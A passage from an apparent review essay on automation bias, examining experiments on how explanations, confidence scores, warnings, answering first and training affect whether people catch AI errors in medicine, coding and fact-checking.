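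Vinas and colleagues argue that the physicians had all the information they needed to reject the labels. The information was less clear than that suggests. No single patient's outcome contradicted the AI, since some patients in each group would recover and some wouldn't. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. Even if exactly 70% of each group recovered, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

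1.96 × √[0.7 × 0.3 × (1/27 + 1/17)] ≈ 0.28

or 28 percentage points. A physician with perfect records could not have ruled out that the "highly sensitive" patients really did recover 20 points more often.

Following the labels also reduced the evidence against them. To learn whether the drug works, a physician has to see what happens to patients who don't get it. The average physician left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated in the first experiment, and only six or seven in the second. A person who acts on an AI's classification can therefore see too few of the cases that would show it is wrong.

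Vinas and colleagues concede that their physicians may have sensibly deferred to an AI in a field they knew nothing about. The experiments had neither a group without labels nor one with labels from a human. In the team's earlier experiments, members of the public responded in much the same way to a classification that the team did not attribute to an AI. In the second experiment, the physicians rated the useless drug 47 even for patients the AI had labelled less sensitive, so part of the error was a general tendency to credit a treatment when most patients recover.

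Physicians also miss errors that they could find one at a time. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and about the same share of the omissions.

Physicians caught omissions and false statements at similar rates. This is mildly surprising if they miss errors because the errors are hidden, since an omission leaves no wrong words to notice and should be harder to catch. But a false statement in a fluent message may be nearly as well hidden, because catching either kind of error requires comparing the message with what the physician knows about the patient. Without a measure of how much comparing the physicians did, the low catch rates could reflect either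 a lack of signal or a lack of effort.

### What is left of each explanation

The claim that people stop checking explains at most six of the 43 misses in the programming experiment. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that people stop after an easy check that was unlikely to find anything and check more usefully once they have reason to expect an error. People improved after feedback and after the instruction about security, even though the errors were no more visible than before.

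Those gains also show that it is only partly right to say the system hides the failure. Silent failures can be detected, and some participants found every one of the six defects from the same screen that misled the others. But that view is right that most people who missed a defect had tried to check and had used tests that could not expose it. More checking of the same kind would not have helped them. They needed to know where to look, which they could have learned from the system, from an instruction or from their own knowledge.

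The participants who misread revealing evidence and the physicians who kept believing the labels give some support to the view that AI advice leads people to make the same errors as the AI. But neither study compared people who had seen the AI's answer with people who hadn't, so neither can show that the answer caused the misreading.

### An experiment to separate signal from effort

A better test would keep the defect the same and vary the signal and the incentive independently. Billing would be a poor task for it, because three-quarters of participants already caught that defect. The attendance task leaves more room for improvement. Every participant would receive the function that drops members from their second class, and would see one of three messages:

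- all checks passed;
- one further check failed, with no details;
- the check for a member in two classes failed, with the expected and actual results.

Everyone would get a flat fee, and half of the people in each group would also get a substantial bonus if the function was correct. People could submit at any time without fixing the defect, whatever the message. The researchers would record time and tests, as Dissanayake and colleagues did. They would also give some people a correct function with the message that a check had failed, to measure how often a false alarm leads people to spoil good code.

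If people mainly lack effort, the bonus should raise the catch rate even when all checks pass. If they mainly lack suspicion, the bare message should raise it even for people paid a flat fee. If they don't know where to look, the bare message should help little and the detailed message should help a lot. Anyone who submits the faulty function after seeing the detailed message has either misread the evidence or doesn't care, and the bonus would help distinguish between these explanations.

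The groups would have to be much larger than the groups of 12 and six people that produced the result on short-lived vigilance. Each of the six groups would need about 90 people, or about 540 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 25% to 45%. The people who receive the correct function would be additional.

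## Whether explanations, confidence scores and warnings help people catch errors

Developers can tell users which check failed only if a test has found the error. For other errors, they can offer only more general information: the AI's reasons for its answer, an estimate of how reliable the answer is, or a warning that it may be wrong.

A higher catch rate alone doesn't show that an explanation, confidence score or warning works. Suppose an AI gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and a reviewer with a d′ of 1 catches 50 of the errors and needlessly rejects 143 correct outputs. A message that makes the reviewer more suspicious, but no better at telling errors from correct outputs, might lead them to catch 69 errors and needlessly reject 278 correct outputs. This general distrust adds about seven needless rejections for each extra error caught. With selective detection, the reviewer catches more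 errors without needlessly rejecting more correct outputs.

### Reasons for an answer

An explanation can help readers catch an error if it contains something they can check, such as a sum that doesn't add up. But a tidy argument can also make a wrong conclusion persuasive, and readers may then see no need to check it.

Many early experiments found that explanations improved the decisions people made with AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those experiments would have done better alone, so anything that made people agree with it more would have raised their scores. They recruited 1,626 people and chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good: judging whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had help saw the AI's recommendation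 and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI.

On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, not a significant difference. On both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference that average accuracy doesn't show.

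The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving participants' accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's errors there were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and became warier of the AI.

Highlighted words are a crude explanation compared with the paragraph of argument a chatbot now gives. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations like these on 308 people in the United States. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether the answer came with an explanation, links to three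 sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

Explanations made people more trusting in general, so they rejected fewer answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more selective. They caught 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers and rejected 6 points fewer of the right ones. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the improvement in catching wrong answers. Catch rates were low partly because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one.

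Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. Those who did caught 37.0% of the wrong answers, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. The links may not explain the whole difference, because people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors, even though the sources were real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant sources would presumably help less.

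Some explanations of wrong answers contained contradictions that revealed the error. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 16.7% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three explanations had contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so those three questions may also have been easier.

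### When an explanation helps

An explanation helps people catch an error when it is easier to check than the answer, and when the check would come out differently if the answer were wrong. Anyone can compare 213 million with 430 million in a few seconds, while checking the answer from scratch means looking up both populations. Such an explanation reduces the effort of checking and raises the chance of finding the error, both of which matter in the earlier condition for when a check is worthwhile.

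In the billing example, the agent's note that it added up "the charges that still stand" does neither. If the note instead listed a member with a $40 charge, a $40 refund and a total of $40, the programmer could see the mistake without opening the code. The nursing study's annotations may have failed partly because nurses still needed clinical judgement to interpret the marked data.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%. It also describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people made better decisions when shown where and why the AI might fail than when given a general account of its reasoning.

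An explanation that is hard to check may raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's prediction and then its explanation. After the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81, while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%.

### Medical students and wrong explanations

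Reasons for a diagnosis are often hard to check. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 written cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, and divided the points again. The advice was right about 73% of the time. Some students saw only the advice, and others also saw clinical reasons for it.

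When the advice was right, students who saw reasons gave the correct diagnosis an average of 93.7%, against 87.4% for those who did not. When the advice was wrong, they gave it 9.4%, against 14.3%. (These are the group averages. The paper's summary gives somewhat smaller effects, of 4.3 and 4.6 points.)

The harm fell mainly on students who could have caught the error. Students whose first choice was correct gave that diagnosis an average of 79.9% before they saw wrong advice. Afterwards they gave it 35.7% if the advice came without reasons and 21.3% if it came with them. Much of the benefit of reasons was among students whose first choice was wrong. When the advice was right, these students ended up giving the correct diagnosis 88.4% with reasons and 74.6% without.

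Khanna and colleagues then calculated how accurate a student would have to think the AI was for the change in the student's estimate to make sense. If p is the probability the student first gave to the diagnosis the AI recommends, and μ is the AI's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

probability afterwards = pμ ÷ [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ) ÷ 4]

The 4 reflects the assumption that the AI's errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses. A student who initially gives each diagnosis a 20% probability should raise the one the AI recommends to 73%. A student who raises it to 88% is treating the AI as if it were right 88% of the time.

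| | Implied accuracy without reasons | Implied accuracy with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 83.9% | 88.2% |
| Advice was wrong | 75.8% | 79.2% |

By this measure, the students trusted the AI too much even when it gave no reasons, and giving reasons added 3 or 4 points whether the advice was right or wrong. The formula may overstate the excess trust, because it treats advice as only a verdict. A clinical reason can also remind a student of a fact about the disease, which is sensible to learn from. This is a weaker defence of the students' trust when the advice was wrong, because the reasons then moved them further from the truth.

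Reasons still improved average accuracy by about 3 points because the advice was usually right. If the two effects stayed the same size, reasons would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2). A hospital might therefore include reasons to improve its diagnoses on average, but it would have grounds to leave them out if it relies on its physicians to catch the AI's mistakes.

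### Telling people how accurate the AI is

An overall accuracy figure can help people decide how much checking an AI needs, but it can't identify which outputs are wrong. A high figure may also make people complacent, and a low one may lead them to ignore good advice.

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested this with 645 people, who did not need medical training. Participants searched 200 breast scans, 12 of which contained a cancer that the researchers had pasted in. Six groups had software that drew red boxes around suspicious areas, and a seventh had no software. Depending on the group, the software correctly marked the cancer in 33%, 67% or 83% of the scans that had one. Three of the six groups knew this rate in advance.

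Knowing the software's accuracy made no difference to how many cancers people missed. It led to more false alarms when the software found 33% or 67% of the cancers, but not when it found 83%. People who knew the accuracy were also worse overall at telling scans with cancer from scans without. So the information had the drawback of general distrust without helping people find more cancers. However, the result for misses covers all cancers, including those the software marked correctly, so it doesn't show how often people caught the software's errors.

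Kunar and colleagues suggest that the figure made people trust the software too much, but concede that it may have made them use it too little. The second explanation fits better, because false alarms rose only when participants learned that the software was poor, and then came close to the level of the group without software. These participants may have stopped using the boxes, and so no longer considered that a scan without a box was less likely to contain a cancer.

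The 83% figure was also easy to misread as the chance that a given box was right. The software put boxes on 47 of the 188 healthy scans in every group. Even the best version drew 58 boxes, of which only 10 marked a cancer, so a given box was right 17% of the time. But if participants had misread the figure this way, false alarms should have risen in the group that heard it, and they did not.

### Calibration and discrimination

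Unlike an overall figure, a confidence score for each output can show people which outputs to check. But when a wrong output has a high score, the score can discourage people from checking it and finding the error.

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. A perfectly calibrated score can still fail to discriminate, in which case it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

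For example, two AI systems each produce 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Confidence shown | Outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 100 | 20 |
| System B | 96% | 50 | 2 |
| | 64% | 50 | 18 |

Both systems are calibrated. A reviewer with time to check 50 outputs can only pick System A's outputs at random, and will come across about 10 of the errors. With System B, the reviewer can check the 50 low-scoring outputs, which contain 18 errors. If System B were overconfident and showed 99% and 90% instead, its scores would no longer be calibrated, but they would still be lower for the same 50 outputs. But the reviewer might decide that an output with 90% confidence didn't need checking. *Learning to Trust* (2026) notes that people often take such scores at face value.

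The AI that judged reviews for Bansal and colleagues resembled System B. In each set of 50 reviews, it made eight errors, seven of them among the 25 reviews where its confidence was lowest. The researchers tried to use this pattern by highlighting evidence for both possible answers when confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The low score gave them a reason to doubt the AI, but they still had to work out the right answer. We can't tell from this experiment how much the scores themselves helped, because everyone who saw the AI's recommendation also saw its score.

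Expressing uncertainty can also make people follow advice less, whether it is right or wrong. Some of the medical students saw the AI's advice as probabilities for several diagnoses. When the advice came without reasons, these students gave the correct diagnosis 18.2% of the time after wrong advice, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single diagnosis. After right advice, they gave it 85.7% of the time, compared with 89.0%. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, the gain and the loss almost cancel out.

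### Fact-checkers and confident AI

The fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier, from *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), measured how confidence scores affect effort. In it, 1,501 people judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They had a link to a Google search and earned 35 cents for each right answer. They also saw GPT-4o's probability that the statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when this probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

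Much of that reduction is sensible, because checking is less useful when an error is less likely. A second stage, with about 2,000 other people, suggests that the harm was small. People who saw the scores used outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69% for people who did not, and spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48. Their accuracy was still higher, at 72.3% compared with 68.9%. These figures don't show whether they caught more of the AI's errors or only followed more of its correct answers.

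Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how likely people would have been to judge statements correctly using only their own information, not what the AI told them. That chance fell noticeably only for statements the AI was fairly sure were false, where it dropped by 2.7 points.

Participants lost more accuracy by overruling the AI when its confidence was high. When its confidence that a statement was true or false exceeded about 70%, they would have done better to copy its answer. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found themselves, which a better confidence score would not correct. Of the statements that participants were certain were false, 29% were true.

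The scores were more useful for deciding which statements people should judge. When the AI judged the statements it was confident about and people judged the rest while seeing its scores, accuracy was 74.9%. When people judged the same kind of uncertain statements without seeing a score for each one, accuracy was 74.7%, not significantly different. This division of work gives the best average accuracy, but nobody checks the AI's confident answers, so any errors among them go uncaught.

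People have less to add when the AI is better. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search judged 86.4% of the statements correctly alone. Agarwal and colleagues predict 86.7% if people judge only those Sol is uncertain about, and 83.0% if people make every decision after seeing Sol's score. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's scores as participants responded to GPT-4o's in 2024.

### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

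A warning can make people suspect an error that has no visible signs. But a general warning appears with right and wrong outputs alike, so it may only make people distrust all of them, and people who see it every day may stop noticing it.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments with an easy task. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of invented tissue samples by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled each of 60 samples as positive or negative, and was wrong on the 10 samples that had one particular mix, such as 40% dark and 60% light. Participants then diagnosed 25 more samples without the AI.

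In the first experiment, 175 students were told either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third also had a group that worked without the AI throughout.

| | Wrong advice rejected | Errors on the reverse mix, where advice was right |
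|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 80% | 6% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 71% | 5% |
| Experiment 2: warning | 83% | 6% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 70% | 6% |
| Experiment 3: warning | 68% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 65% | 3% |

In the first experiment, people who were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time caught more errors than people who were told nothing, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the samples with AI advice. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly, so the data don't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy.

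The general warning helped people catch errors in the second experiment but had no significant effect in the third while the AI was on. In the two experiments combined, people caught about 76% of errors with the warning and 68% without it, so the benefit is probably real but modest. In the third experiment, people without any AI got 96% of the same samples right, so the warning recovered very little of the accuracy people lost by seeing the AI's wrong labels.

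In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, after the AI was off, warned participants got 15% of the critical samples wrong, unwarned participants 24%, and people who had never had the AI 6%. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups, which would show an effect of the warning, was not significant. Vicente and Matute also report that the warning protected people at this stage, but the only support is that the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI and the warned group did not.

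Where warnings raised the catch rate, they hardly changed errors on samples with correct advice. This is encouraging, but it probably depends on the task. Participants could see which colour was more common, so a suspicious person who looked again usually found that correct advice was correct. With a difficult X-ray or a long contract, a second look might leave people just as unsure, and they would distrust good advice as well as bad.

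Participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, people who had been told nothing about its accuracy estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors, yet that group followed the wrong advice about a third of the time. A general warning adds little for people who know that some answers are wrong but don't consider whether the one they are reading is wrong.

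The wording of a warning may affect how carefully people check. *The message matters* describes an earlier experiment in which people searched scans more thoroughly after the researchers described the detection software as more fallible. A warning about a specific weakness should help more, as it did when code reviewers learned that the researchers were interested in security. In Vicente and Matute's task, a warning that named the mix of colours the AI got wrong would have shown participants which samples to judge for themselves. But specific warnings can also fail. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people learned about an AI's limitations and likely sources of error and still followed its wrong advice. Developers can also give specific warnings only about weaknesses they have already found.

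## Whether judging first, training and prompts to slow down help

Unlike explanations and warnings, which change what people see, some methods change what people do. They have people answer before the AI does, wait before they can see its advice, or practise with an AI that fails. If people miss errors because they don't look, or because the AI's answer sways them, these methods could help even when nothing on the screen reveals the error.

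### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing procedures make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this. The most direct version with an AI is to have people record their own answer before they see the AI's.

An independent first answer should help in two ways. People interpret the evidence before the AI can influence how they read it. And if the AI then disagrees, they know at least one of the answers is wrong, so a silent failure becomes partly visible. Before running the agent's function, the programmer in the billing example could write down what a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund should owe. A programmer who had written "zero" would probably notice that the function returned $40, while someone who saw the $40 first might think of a reason for it.

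In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found early evidence that cognitive forcing works. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing another ingredient.

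Some participants worked without the AI, and some saw its advice immediately. The rest had one of three kinds of cognitive forcing: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
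| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing raised the share of AI errors people caught from 8% to 27%. But people with no AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the averages imply that it fell from about 72% to about 67% when the AI was right, so participants also rejected some good advice.

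The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports making people pause but doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting half a minute.

Participants rated the systems with forcing as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64 for immediate advice). Those who liked a system more, or trusted its AI more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that picks the design with the best user ratings could therefore pick one that lets more errors through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar mismatch among 214 people who reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Forcing that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, but participants thought a "what if" version was more helpful.

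Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy demanding thinking. Their results support this only for the full task, in which participants had to choose both an ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these people's success on the full task from 2% to 11%, while the rise for everyone else, from 3% to 6%, was not significant. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient to remove, which is the part the AI had got wrong.

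### Whether the order matters

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether the order of advice and judgement matters. In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A fictitious AI agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Across the two experiments, wrong advice lowered accuracy most when people saw it before judging.

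Some of this advantage may be automatic, because wrong advice can't affect a judgement that someone has already recorded. An organisation that acts on the final decision also needs to know whether people keep their first answer after seeing the AI's.

A team led by Orson Xu of Columbia University compared final decisions in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians to diagnose a range of skin conditions. Each person judged 12 images with help from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. One group decided alone and then again with the AI's answer. The other decided with the AI's answer and then reconsidered with it hidden. Both groups had therefore seen the same information by their second decision.

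Judging first made no significant difference to accuracy at the second decision. Members of the public who had judged first were 0.5 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), and physicians who had judged first were 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0).

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. This group was larger when participants saw the AI's answer before making their own judgment, by an average of 8.4 percentage points among the public and by 19 percentage points among physicians who saw explanations from a language model. Neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment for other differences between participants.

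Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department about the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, states the result more strongly, saying that clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer" when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, also reports that seeing the AI first made people more deferential, and suggests asking them for their own hypothesis before showing them the AI's. That may be good advice, but the tables in the 2025 preprint are weak evidence for it.

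Another problem with the count of deferential physicians is that it includes people who didn't know the answer. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still get both of two cases wrong 78% of the time (0.885²), and could count as deferential. The low starting accuracy also weakens the claim that expertise protected physicians from wrong advice. Their accuracy barely fell when the AI was wrong, but it may have had very little room to fall.

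### Physicians and an AI that gets worse

In these experiments, the AI was about equally reliable throughout or made a single error at the end. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, instead tested what happens when an AI deteriorates during use. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 residents and 11 experienced physicians.

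Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set it to be right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each sound. The others classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

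Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. The first answers of those who judged alone stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the sounds had not become harder. In the first block, participants with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people had done before seeing its verdict.

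The last block is the clearest test of error detection because every AI verdict in it was wrong, so participants' accuracy was also their catch rate. Those who had judged first caught 52% of the errors, and those who had seen the AI's verdict first caught 65%. With only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with the AI was right, and anyone who then adopted its verdict switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

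The result suggests that judging first gave no large benefit, but it doesn't establish that judging first does harm. Although the gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, each group had only 24 people, so the 12.5-point disadvantage of judging first in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points. That margin leaves room for an advantage of only about 2 points.

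Few participants realised that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked general questions afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it, three from each group. When they asked specifically about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

Many participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. By the third block, those who judged first were significantly less confident in their initial answers, although those answers were as accurate as before. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to question their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI.

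The earlier calculation about when to defer shows why that would be reasonable. When a physician who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, the odds favour the AI's answer by 6 to 1. If the AI is really right only 60% of the time, the odds favour the physician's answer by 8 to 3. The physician's first answer is equally accurate in both cases, but the physician needs to know how reliable the AI is now to decide whether to keep it.

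The experiment has several limits. The blocks always came in the same order, so the effect of each level of reliability can't be separated from the effect of earlier blocks. The task was a single step of a diagnosis, with no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong, so the results for that block could come from the mismatch, the AI's complete failure or both. A real system might also fail more gradually, or only for some patients.

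### When a first answer helps

These results conflict less than they seem to. For people who judge first, the catch rate is roughly

catch rate = a × k

where a is the share of the AI's errors on which the person's own first answer is right, and k is the share of those right answers that the person keeps after seeing the AI's. (This leaves out people who find the right answer only after seeing a wrong one.) If a is 70% and k is 80%, the person catches 56% of the errors. If k drops to 50%, the catch rate drops to 35%. If a is 12%, even someone who never gives in catches only 12%.

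Judging first keeps the AI from affecting a, but it doesn't raise a above what the person can do alone, and it may do little for k. Judging first suited the defendants' cases well because the witness statements pointed clearly to one verdict. The primary care physicians had few right answers to keep. The participants who judged heart sounds often had right answers but gave up too many of them.

People's reasons for changing an answer matter too. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents revised their first readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output, sometimes because it pointed out something they had overlooked and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. Looking again at an overlooked spot gives a resident new evidence about the patient, whereas a change made out of trust rests only on the AI's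 opinion, so it is only as reliable as the AI is at the time.

A hospital could try to raise k by letting people change an answer only if they can name new evidence, but they would probably also reject more good advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people already kept most of their wrong answers when the AI's advice was right.

### A wrong answer and a failing system

Catching an error requires judging only one case correctly, but people have to compare many cases over time to notice that an AI has deteriorated. A physician can correct several wrong verdicts, attribute each to an unusual heart, and never suspect that the AI has changed. Another may realise that the AI has become unreliable without knowing which verdicts are wrong.

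Deterioration is hard to notice from a few cases. If a physician is right 80% of the time and the AI's errors are independent of the physician's, the expected number of disagreements is:

| AI's reliability | Disagreements in 10 cases | Disagreements in 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 52 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 88 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 100 |
| 0% | 8.0 | 160 |

Over ten cases, a drop in the AI's reliability from 90% to 60% adds fewer than two disagreements on average. Even if the AI stayed at 90%, chance would produce four or more disagreements about a quarter of the time. It is therefore unsurprising that participants missed the early decline, though eight disagreements in ten cases should have been a strong clue. Over 200 cases, chance would almost never produce a rise from 52 disagreements to 88.

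A hospital department could collect 200 cases quickly, but somebody has to count how often the physicians and the AI disagree. That count is much more useful if physicians record their answers before they see the AI's, since answers given afterwards will have moved towards the AI's. Judging first might therefore do more to reveal a failing system than to catch individual errors. A rise in disagreements wouldn't show whether the AI, the physicians or the mix of patients had changed, so the department would still need to check some cases against confirmed diagnoses.

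### Prompts about a particular case

Another approach is to prompt people to be careful when the AI is most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of a behavioural nudge, which changes how information is presented but leaves people free to choose. The 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

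The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result is promising, but as in the team's earlier trial, the score covers all six cases, so it doesn't measure how often physicians caught errors. If the whole improvement came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, it would be about 15 points on those cases. The nudge could also have raised scores by helping physicians trust correct recommendations, without exposing any errors.

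The traffic light reminded physicians to slow down, but it also gave them new evidence about each case, because its rating was the average of ratings from three other language models. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, or show whether physicians would have done as well if a light of the same colour had appeared on every case. In the breast-scan experiment by Kunar and colleagues, an overall accuracy figure didn't reduce missed cancers, so the case-by-case rating probably accounted for most of the improvement.

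### Practice with failures

General training in how to use AI does not reliably protect people from its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, faulty advice was associated with much lower scores even though every physician had completed 20 hours of such training. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But letting trainees experience failures can reduce it.

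The best-known evidence is an experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in which participants supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had experienced the aid failing, for instance in training, were more likely to verify its diagnoses.

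A companion experiment, reported by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, shows how specific the lesson is. They trained 24 engineering students on a similar simulation and analysed results from 23. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and an experimenter made sure those students knew it had failed.

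| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |

Experience helped far more than the warning, at least for the first unannounced fault. By the second, the group that had received only the warning had nearly caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from a real failure. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the exact differences are uncertain.

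The lesson did not carry over to other kinds of failure. At the end, the aid announced a fault but gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. Most of them had not checked all the relevant readings, but a fifth had. In an earlier experiment by the same team, wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more, but not watch more closely for unannounced faults. A medical trainee who has seen an AI invent a finding might therefore be no better at noticing when it leaves one out.

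The programmers who caught more silent defects after seeing their earlier results may also have learned from failure, but they had more practice by then too.

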